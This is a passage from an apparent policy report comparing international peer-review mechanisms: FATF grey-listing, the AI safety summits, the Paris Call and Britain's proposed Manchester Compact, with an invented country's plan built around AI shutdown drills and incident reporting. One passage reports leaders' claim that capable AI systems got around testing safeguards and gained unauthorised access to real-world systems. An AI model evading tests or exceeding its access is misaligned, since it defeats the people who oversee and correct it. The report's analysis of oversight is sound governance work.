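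Most of the countries FATF names go on its grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) defines these as countries that have committed to fix their main weaknesses within agreed deadlines. The blacklist is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial transactions, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

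Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list in October 2024 and agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete, which allowed a visit to check that the reforms were working. FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October. Japan's nuclear regulator had put off its follow-up visit because it wasn't ready, but Côte d'Ivoire had good reason to want its visit soon, since it could not leave the list without one.

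Countries join and leave the list regularly. In October 2025, FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). The list had 22 countries and territories in February 2026 (Business Standard, *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*, 2026). In June, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco and Namibia, which brought the total down to 18 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026).

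### How banks turn a listing into a cost

Banks must check risky customers more closely, and regulators fine banks that don't. According to the political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist* about this process, fines for such failures totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered's penalty for money laundering and sanctions breaches was $1.1 billion. But a bank often can't tell which customers are risky, so it relies partly on the country they come from, and FATF's list is easy to add to a statistical model.

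When FATF lists a country, foreign banks may examine its payments more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive. Some decide the business isn't worth the trouble and stop dealing with the country's banks altogether. Companies that trade abroad then pay more, as do families who receive money from relatives overseas. The country's banks seldom ask for stricter regulation, but after a listing they start pressing their government to do what FATF wants. In the Philippines, the companies that handle migrants' remittances were important advocates of reform.

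FATF does not ask banks to do most of this. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that a grey listing does not by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with the listed country. Their obligations come from American law, which requires them to assess risk, and a bank that ignored a public warning might have trouble defending its assessment. So although FATF's own standard is not binding, the pressure on governments comes largely from binding rules on banks.

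### Morse's study of listing and new laws

About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. FATF began its current listing process in February 2010. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that listing was a major cause of the increase, because international banks moved resources away from listed countries.

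To test this, she compared how soon listed and unlisted countries adopted such laws. In estimates from her book, an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having a strong law after 60 months, while a listed country had a chance close to 100 per cent. She also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. The two results are consistent if the second refers to the monthly chance. A 25 per cent chance over five years is equivalent to about 0.5 per cent a month. Eight times that is nearly 4 per cent a month, or about 90 per cent over five years.

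None of the countries FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about a fifth of those it never listed, so its choice of countries was not random. The listed countries had more room to improve, but that does not explain why they overtook the others. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were much slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

It is harder to say how much of the effect came from banks, because a listed country also gets a detailed plan, deadlines and a lot of attention from other governments. Turkey, a FATF member, also faced a threat of suspension. Morse's best evidence for the role of banks is that countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. She also found that lending by foreign banks to banks in listed countries fell by about 14 per cent.

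### Does a listing really cost money?

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether banks punish listed countries. In the finished version, they point out that gaps in the economic data had reduced Morse's lending sample from 47 countries to ten. When they dropped the control variables and used all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF had never listed, the fall in lending shrank to between 2 and 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. With a newer method, they found that listing had no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

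Case-Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks screen customers. Banks use dozens of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients from specialist companies, so a list of countries adds little. The researchers conclude that governments pass laws because they expect being blacklisted to hurt them, and that this expectation persists without good evidence.

Their results do not rule out a substantial cost. The newer method's 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on quarterly bank lending runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, so Morse's 14 per cent is well within it.

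The most recent evidence suggests that grey-listing has a real economic cost. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, used the exact timing of FATF's announcements to separate the effect of grey-listing from other trends. It found that inflows of bank money and other capital fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the fall was reversed after FATF removed a country from the list.

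Listing very probably led governments to pass laws sooner, and it probably costs at least some countries money. Where the cost was small, the fear of it may have been enough. But the slow recovery is a serious flaw in the design. A country whose government does everything FATF asks can keep losing money even after it is taken off the list, because FATF can't make foreign banks reopen accounts.

### Better laws, weak results

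FATF's own figures show how much less governments have achieved in practice than on paper. They give the average share of satisfactory grades across 120 countries and territories that FATF and its regional bodies evaluated between 2013 and 2021.

| | Laws and institutions | Results in practice |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries, in regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

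In 2012 the overall figure for laws was 36 per cent. The gap between laws and results is especially wide for company ownership, where 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws but only 9 per cent got good results. Only 10 per cent supervised banks and other businesses effectively. FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without paying attention to results.

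The table somewhat exaggerates the gap, because FATF updated the grades for laws after countries reported improvements but left the grades for results unchanged. For example, about half of the countries satisfied the recommendation on assessing risk when they were first evaluated, and 75 per cent did after the updates. About a third got good results on the corresponding outcome. The gap was therefore about 17 percentage points at the time of the evaluations, and the updates make it look more than twice as large.

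Many governments also seem to have assessed their risks to prepare for the evaluation rather than to fight crime. FATF looked more closely at 59 countries and found that nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing risks less than a year before the evaluators arrived. For more than half, it was their first. One would expect this timing if governments were trying to avoid embarrassment. The assessments may still have been useful, but the authorities had little time to act on them before the visit.

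FATF has responded to box-ticking by grading results as well as laws, and it is giving results more weight in its latest round of evaluations. This is an improvement on counting laws, and few of the other processes covered so far do anything comparable. But the grades are still experts' judgments about how well institutions work. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to know whether countries with better grades have less money laundering. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse reports that they become fewer and less deadly after countries adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. She adds that this is only a correlation, since a government worried about terrorism will probably be taking other measures against it too.

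### Charities and poorer countries

The rules harm some people who have nothing to do with financial crime. A bank earns very little from a small charity that sends money to a war zone and could face a large fine for a mistake, so closing the account may be cheaper than investigating it. Governments can also use the rules against their critics by presenting new controls on non-profits as FATF requirements. Such controls have a plausible justification, because about a third of the 59 countries regarded the misuse of non-profits as a serious terrorist financing threat.

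ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on non-profit law, collected case studies of foreign-agent laws and similar measures from civil society groups in Central Europe, the Western Balkans, Central Asia and the EU's eastern neighbours. Groups that have had trouble are probably the most likely to respond, so the case studies can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are.

FATF has told countries that their checks on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't increase a bank's profit on a small charity's account or reduce the fines the bank could face.

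Poorer countries have a similar problem on a larger scale. Morse says that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks serving local businesses now have only one each, and that for a time no bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. She attributes the wider decline in such banking links to several causes besides FATF, including other banking regulations. In the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Al-Jarani argues that developing countries can't spare the resources to follow the rules but can't risk being blacklisted, and that rich countries should stop imposing the system on the poorest.

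The ratings support the point about resources. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes graded in the world's least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF responded that month by agreeing to tailor its assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms. This should save some governments from writing laws they have no staff to enforce, but it will do less for those already on the list.

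### Powerful members

FATF's members write the rules, but most of the countries that have to follow them are not members. None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list after October 2026 is a member in its own right, partly because members do better in their evaluations. Members can still be listed, as Greece, Turkey and South Africa have been.

The criteria also leave FATF a lot of choice about which countries to list. On average, countries outside FATF got satisfactory grades on 14 per cent of the eleven outcomes and failed the other nine or ten, which is enough for a special review if at least two of the grades are low. FATF cannot list all of these countries, so it also considers factors such as the size of a country's financial system and its progress since the evaluation. Both are reasonable, but they make listing less automatic than the numerical thresholds suggest.

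The United States is the hardest case, because even a terrible report would be unlikely to have the usual consequences. International banks can do without customers in a small economy much more easily than they can do without American ones. Morse notes that leaks of financial documents such as the Pandora Papers revealed money held in the United States because of its laws on trusts and real estate. FATF's members approved new evaluations of the United States and Mexico in October 2026, for publication in December. The American report will show how frank reviewers are with the most powerful member.

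### What a similar device for AI would need

AI has no standard that evaluators could use in this way. The OECD's principles have wide support, but governments find them too general to turn into practical measures. An evaluator can look up whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime. An AI standard would need requirements about as specific, such as a law that makes developers test their most capable models for certain dangers before release. Britain plans to propose technical standards for AI, which could supply some of this detail.

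Governments would then need a way to rate one another, and FATF's experience suggests that they should grade results from the start. Evaluators could ask whether the testing body has enough skilled staff, whether companies give it access to unreleased models, and what happened the last time a test went badly. They would also have to return much more often than once a decade, since a rating of a country's AI supervision could be out of date within a year.

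The outside party would be the hardest to find. Cloud providers, chip suppliers, insurers, investors and large customers could all make it harder for AI developers in a badly rated country to do business. Banks act on FATF's warnings because their regulators can fine them for taking on risky customers. Companies that deal with AI developers would need a similar reason to give up revenue, and their governments would probably have to provide it by law.

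Even then, a list would work best on countries that depend on foreign companies. It might persuade a medium-sized country that wants foreign investment in data centres to set up a proper testing body. The most capable models come mainly from the United States and China. Developers there have large home markets and much of the world wants their products, so a bad rating would put much less pressure on either government.

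## Summit pledges on AI safety and the proposed Manchester Compact

No government risks being blacklisted for neglecting AI safety, and few have had to explain their frontier AI policies to other governments. Most promises governments have made to one another about AI safety come from four summits between 2023 and 2026 and two joint statements in autumn 2026.

### Four summits and no follow-up

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced that every country present, including the United States and China, had signed a statement on AI's risks. The signatories agreed to identify the risks they shared and to develop national policies in response, while recognising that their approaches might differ. The open method of coordination starts in much the same way, but the governments at Bletchley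 set no date for the policies and assigned nobody to read them.

The Bletchley summit did lead to a regular scientific report on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work with advice from experts whom governments nominate. The report gives governments a shared description of the problem, but it doesn't assess what any of them has done about it.

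At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made the promise that would have been easiest to check. They agreed to work on shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They intended to make progress before the next summit, in Paris.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the Paris summit in February 2025, lists six main priorities, and the thresholds are not among them. One priority is to make AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, and "safe, secure and trustworthy". The summit's concrete results included a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's use of energy. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the statement, including China, but the United States and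 the United Kingdom did not. A review in Paris would only have required asking each of the 27 governments what threshold it had proposed, but the summit had no procedure for this.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and ended with another voluntary declaration.

The summits lack follow-up partly because they have no permanent staff. Each host chose a new theme, and nobody was responsible for bringing up the previous year's promises. Interest in safety was also falling. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a general shift in 2025 towards innovation, sovereignty and competition, and notes that G7 leaders hardly discussed the governance of leading models that June. The Nuclear Security Summits also had little peer review, but each leader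 at least reported on the pledges from the previous meeting.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Officials have exchanged information much more regularly through the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several governments connected their institutes in a network in 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

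The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. They showed one another their testing tools, discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and completed their first joint guide to good practice. They have also run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results.

These exchanges are the closest AI safety has come to the learning that Comley saw in the OECD's economic reviews. When two institutes test the same model and get different results, at least one probably has a problem with its method, and both have reason to find out which. It also helps that the participants are specialists and that the answer doesn't embarrass any government. The joint guide is only a few months old, so it is too early to expect evidence that an institute has rewritten a test because of it.

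But the institutes examine models and methods, and no member has to explain its government's policy to the others. A reviewer could ask, for example, why the American institute's budget is so small, or what a government did the last time its institute found something alarming. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, although most of the leading Western developers are American.

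The network has lasted through a lot of political change. The American body, originally the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, the British one replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the network's name now includes "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The United States was still a member in July 2026, two months before President Trump, at the UN, rejected international control of AI. Technical cooperation may survive such disagreements because it requires little of governments.

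### Two statements in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders signed it, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they made three requests:

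- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

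Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be. Ministers in Seoul had agreed to work on them more than two years earlier.

The signatories asked much of others but promised almost nothing specific on behalf of their own governments. An opposition politician in Norway, for example, could not use the text to show that Norway had fallen behind, because Norway did not say what it would do or by when.

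Canada's reaction shows why a plan with dates would help. Two days after the launch, journalists asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was taking the lead internationally (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI. Both may be good policies, but they could not have resulted from a statement launched only two days earlier.

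The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

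The other statement, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments that signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and reports that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

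The Paris Call contains more commitments that a reviewer could check. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the institutes' network, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments are also to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A reviewer could find out whether a country has a whistleblower channel and how many people have used it.

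Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without people to follow them up. The repository will not provide that follow-up for governments, because its entries will describe models.

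### The G20, the UN and China

Three wider forums also deal with AI governance, but none appears to ask governments for national plans on frontier AI that other governments would review.

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, has issued texts on AI for a decade. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found that every presidency presented AI as a matter for cooperation and that none of the documents described it as a race. This is evidence of how governments write communiqués, but it is weak evidence of what they do, since several of them were competing hard over AI in the same years. The G20's first AI principles, from 2019, were non-binding and drew on the OECD's. Its latest, the Carolina Principles of September 2026, favour light regulation. They would be a poor basis for peer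 review, because a government can follow that preference by doing nothing.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance next meets in May 2027. Its members include nearly every country, and it is meant for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. It could become a place for presenting national plans, but no government currently has to bring one.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. The proposal focused on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and on coordinating development strategies, rules and technical standards. Coordinating strategies could in principle involve governments reading one another's plans. But such an exchange could not reveal much about frontier AI unless China, one of the two leading AI powers, accepted questions about its own developers.

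### Britain's proposed compact

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

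Burnham hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

There is little to assess beyond these four aims. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says few people know what form the compact will take. It adds that Britain will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. Downing Street's announcement mentions neither national plans nor peer review, but it doesn't exclude them.

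Much will depend on which governments have to agree. The G20 works by consensus, so a text for the whole group would need the consent of the American administration, under whose presidency the G20 produced the Carolina Principles. British officials have discussed a "coalition of the willing" as an alternative, which The National also reports. Its members could accept commitments with deadlines and regular questions from one another, but they might then be reviewing one another's policies on models that companies build outside the coalition.

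### A Paris Agreement for AI, or a treaty with inspectors

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, has called for an "AI Paris Agreement". The climate agreement's approach is clearly attractive for AI because governments disagree so much about the subject. Each government would write its own plan, so a country without AI companies could concentrate on its hospitals and power grid, while another concentrated on testing models. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the November meeting in Paris that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, and this design would let them. Governments would also be bound to file a plan, which might prevent the neglect that followed Bletchley and Seoul.

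The Paris Agreement's national plans have done little to lower expected warming, which is one reason for doubt. Another is that partial participation works less well for AI risk than for emissions. If 50 countries cut their emissions, they reduce warming a little even if the rest do nothing. But if 50 governments supervise their developers well, a single badly controlled model from a country that does not could still cause the disaster they were trying to prevent.

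This is the main argument for a treaty with verification. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that in September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at leading AI companies, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* quotes their call for the lines to be "clear and verifiable". By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

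Some developers also want an international body with real power. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that such a body should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, so each needs to know that the others are slowing down too, and a national plan that nobody can verify does not give them that assurance.

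Verification would probably start with the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. Governments would declare their biggest data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and check that nobody was using them for a prohibited training run. Even people who want a treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence until someone can build it safely admit that such a treaty would have serious drawbacks. It would delay useful applications and hurt investors, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and the powers needed to enforce the treaty might help authoritarian governments.

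Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects to seeking a global agreement. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations take years while companies carry on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers to account by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. The slow progress of the Council of Europe's AI convention supports his point about time. But existing law can be delayed too, as when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

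A verified treaty would address the danger more directly than national plans, but it needs the firm consent of the two governments least likely to give it. National plans need much less agreement, so they are worth considering for the Manchester Compact even if a treaty would be better.

### One country's plan under the compact

Suppose a group of governments agrees the compact in November 2027 and each member promises a national plan by June 2028. Varland, an invented country of 15 million people, has a small AI safety institute and several large data centres but no frontier developer. Its plan might contain one commitment for each of the four aims.

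| Aim | Commitment and date | Indicator | Reviewer's question | Evidence of policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | From March 2029, no AI agent may run parts of the power grid or state computer systems unless staff have shown that they can shut it down | Share of these agents that passed an unannounced shutdown drill in the past year | Which agents failed, and were they still running a week later? | A regulation that is new since the plan, and records of agents that operators disconnected or changed |
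| Disclosure of risks and incidents | From January 2029, developers and operators must report serious incidents within 72 hours | Share of the incidents found by others that companies had also reported | Which incidents did you learn about from the press? | Penalties for silence, or a public warning that officials issued because of a report |
| Independent assessment | From September 2028, state bodies may use a frontier model only if independent evaluators have tested it | Share of the frontier models in state use that meet this condition | Which contract did you refuse or delay? | A contract that officials refused or changed and would have signed under the old rules |
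| Public benefit | By December 2030, all 12 health regions use AI to help read cancer scans | Waiting times and missed cancers in regions with and without the system | Where did it make no difference, and what did you do next? | New money in the health budget, and hospitals that use the system |

Varland could report on all four without changing anything. It could publish guidelines on human oversight, open a web page for incident reports, announce a partnership with an evaluator and list the AI projects its hospitals already had. The last column is meant to show when this happens. For that to work, the plan should begin with a dated list of everything Varland had already adopted or funded by November 2027, so that reviewers can exclude those measures when they judge what the compact has changed.

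The drills for human control have to be unannounced because operators can prepare for scheduled ones, as many governments seem to have done before FATF's evaluations. A pass rate of 100 per cent would warrant more questions, since it may mean the drills are too easy.

The number of incidents that companies report can be a misleading indicator of how many occur. Suppose that companies report 40 serious incidents in the first year, and that journalists and security agencies independently find 30, of which companies had reported 12, or 40 per cent. If companies reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total (40 divided by 0.4). The next year, companies report 70 incidents, including 21 of the 30 that others find. The share has risen to 70 per cent, but the estimated total is still 100. Someone who counted only the reports would conclude that incidents had risen by three-quarters,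 when companies had in fact reported a larger share of them. The method is rough, because companies find it harder to hide incidents that reach the press. The true share is therefore probably lower than the estimate, and the true total higher.

Varland has no frontier developer to regulate, so it uses its position as a customer to get independent assessment. The plan should define "independent", because a developer could otherwise choose a friendly evaluator. Varland could adopt the criteria in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others. Evaluators should keep full control over what they write, and should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings.

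Varland could choose at random which health regions get the cancer scan system first. The regions still waiting would serve as a control group, so reviewers could learn whether the policy had an effect as well as whether it existed.

Public benefit is also the easiest aim for governments to meet, since most of them want more AI in hospitals anyway. If reviewers gave each plan a single overall grade, a successful health programme could make up for Varland doing nothing about shutdown drills. Reviewers should therefore grade the four aims separately.

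### When two countries build the frontier models

Even if Varland's plan worked perfectly, most of the danger could remain, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Suppose, for illustration, that those two countries account for 90 per cent of the risk from frontier AI and the rest of the world for 10 per cent. If peer review led every other government to halve its share, the total risk would fall by 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if it led only the American and Chinese governments to cut theirs by a tenth.

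A compact without the two countries could still have some influence on their companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed the Paris Call although their own government did not, so foreign governments can sometimes deal with developers directly. If Varland and 20 other members all refused to use untested models, a developer might find it easier to arrange one good independent test than to lose all those customers. But Google and Meta did not endorse the Paris Call, and a company that signs voluntarily can change its mind. Customers also cannot see what a developer does with a model it keeps for its own use.

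Varland's plan would do more to protect Varland itself. A country that can shut down the agents in its power grid and learns about incidents within three days is safer whichever country the faulty or hostile system comes from. Britain had reason to consider such preparation in November 2026, when a cyberattack forced its work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This protection is a good reason for smaller countries to write plans, but it reduces the damage from a dangerous model more than the chance that someone builds one.

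### When the evidence is secret or belongs to companies

FATF's evaluators can read a country's laws and interview its police, but much of the important evidence for a review of Varland's plan would be on a company's computers in another country. The results of a dangerous-capability test are commercially sensitive, and a detailed description of how a model helped plan a biological attack could be dangerous to publish.

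The reviewers would have to rely on people who had seen the evidence. Varland's institute, or an evaluator working inside the company, could see the full results and give other governments a short statement of which model it tested, for how long, with what access, and whether anything stopped it from reaching a conclusion. The Paris Call's public repository could hold the parts that are safe to publish. Many members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety already do something similar, publishing some information and keeping some confidential.

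Such a statement would still have to be informative. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised to outside evaluators produces useful results. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and see only what the company had prepared. Reviewers could ask every evaluator to list the requests the company refused. They would have reason to be suspicious if the list was always empty, and would learn more from a long list than from a general assurance of cooperation.

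A reviewer with full access could establish that Varland required a competent test and acted on the result, but nobody can yet certify that a model that passed is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a November 2026 letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### When models change faster than plans

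If Varland submits its plan in June 2028 and reviewers visit a year later, the first review will take place in mid-2029. In 2025, Shamir and Khullar cited an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents in mid-2029 would complete tasks about 20 times as long as they could in December 2026. Task length would grow about 35-fold over a three-year review cycle like the nuclear one, and more than threefold even over a single year. The pace may have changed since, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. Even so, reviewers working from a 2028 plan could easily spend the visit asking about models no longer in use.

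Some commitments would stay useful longer than others. Varland's rule about the power grid covers any agent that runs part of it, including agents built after officials wrote the plan. A rule that named particular models or set a fixed amount of computing power would need constant revision. The condition on state contracts falls in between, because a developer may replace a tested model with a new version within months. The condition would have to cover each major update as well as the original purchase, which would give a small number of evaluators more work.

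A yearly cycle with quarterly figures would help, but it would also produce more paperwork, which was a problem in the EU's open method too. It would probably be better to keep full reviews fairly infrequent and hold a short one after certain events, such as a serious incident or the appearance of a model with a new dangerous capability. The institutes' network could meet within days of the event and ask each member what it had done.

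Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the November 2027 summit to act. Members could start these short reviews before they agree on the rest of the compact, but they would first have to decide which capabilities trigger a review. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul agreed to work on that question.

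## What the cases share, and how they compare with binding rules and common standards

The AI summits lack most of what the other seven cases have. Governments submit no plans, and nobody examines what they have done.

| Case | What governments submit | Who reviews | What the public can read | What follows failure | Best evidence of policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU employment strategy and European Semester | Yearly plans and reports | Other governments at first, later mainly the Commission | Reports and recommendations | Usually the same advice again; since 2021, possible loss of recovery money | Ireland's jobseeker interviews; Belgium's pension reforms |
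| EU Coordinated Plan on AI | National AI strategies | Nobody regularly; later the EU's auditors and the OECD | Strategies and occasional comparisons | Nothing | Some governments probably wrote strategies sooner |
| OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe | Survey answers and self-assessments; treaty reports not yet due | Mainly the organisations' staff and the country itself | A policy database and country reports | Nothing so far | No clear national example |
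| Paris Agreement | Climate plans every five years, progress reports every two | Technical experts, then other governments | Plans, reports, questions and answers | No penalty | Germany's stricter climate law of 2021 |
| Nuclear safety and security | Safety reports every three years; summit pledges until 2016 | Other governments, and IAEA teams by invitation | Summaries and most national reports | More questions at the next meeting | Japan's inspection reform after 2016 |
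| Open Government Partnership | Action plans, now single commitments | The Partnership's own experts | Plans, scores and warning letters | Suspension or loss of membership | Stronger results where officials met regularly with civil society |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Evidence for evaluators, then progress reports | Experts from other governments, then all members | Ratings, reports and two lists of offenders | Listing, which can drive away foreign money | Listed countries passed terrorist financing laws much sooner |
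| AI summits | Joint statements only | Nobody | The statements | Nothing | None that a review produced |

In every case where governments had to file a document on a schedule, most eventually did. Far fewer changed a law, budget or institution because of a review, and the cases where this happened differed widely in design.

### Five features of the cases

A precise commitment lets other people tell whether a government has kept it. Austria's unions could count childcare places, and Irish officials could check whether a jobseeker had received a letter after six months. The OECD's AI principles are too vague to check this way. But a precise commitment can still be easy to keep. The EU beat its €20 billion target for AI investment while falling further behind the United States, and governments finished about 80 per cent of their 2010 nuclear security pledges, which they had chosen themselves.

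Independent reviewers have been better at revealing failure than at preventing it. The EU's auditors found that the annual reviews of the Coordinated Plan had never taken place, but the Commission still rejected national investment targets. The Open Government Partnership's experts found that only 15 per cent of commitments made government significantly more open. Nobody has scored the nuclear summit pledges that strictly. Processes with better reviewers therefore tend to look less successful, which makes success rates from different cases a poor guide to which design works.

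Publicity has helped mainly where somebody had a use for the information, as when Belgian ministers used EU pension figures and foreign banks used FATF's list. But it may also make reviewers less frank.

The evidence is strongest for money and penalties, but it is mostly about whether governments pass laws. FATF's listings sped up legislation and the EU's recovery fund seems to have helped get laws passed, but there is much less evidence that either changed what happened in practice. Penalties can also lead governments to leave an agreement, as Kyoto's did with Canada.

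In nearly all the clearest examples of policy change, domestic groups used the findings. Ireland's enterprise department wanted the interviews, German judges and activists used the Paris temperature goal, and Japan's new nuclear regulator accepted criticism that the old one had ignored. This is the most consistent pattern in the cases, but it is hard to interpret because countries where people are already pressing for a reform are also the most likely to adopt it without a review.

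### Where several features changed together

FATF's results are difficult to credit to a single feature. Listed and unlisted countries were subject to the same 40 recommendations, so Morse's comparison isolates the effect of listing from that of the common standard. But listing brings embarrassment, deadlines and pressure from banks all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

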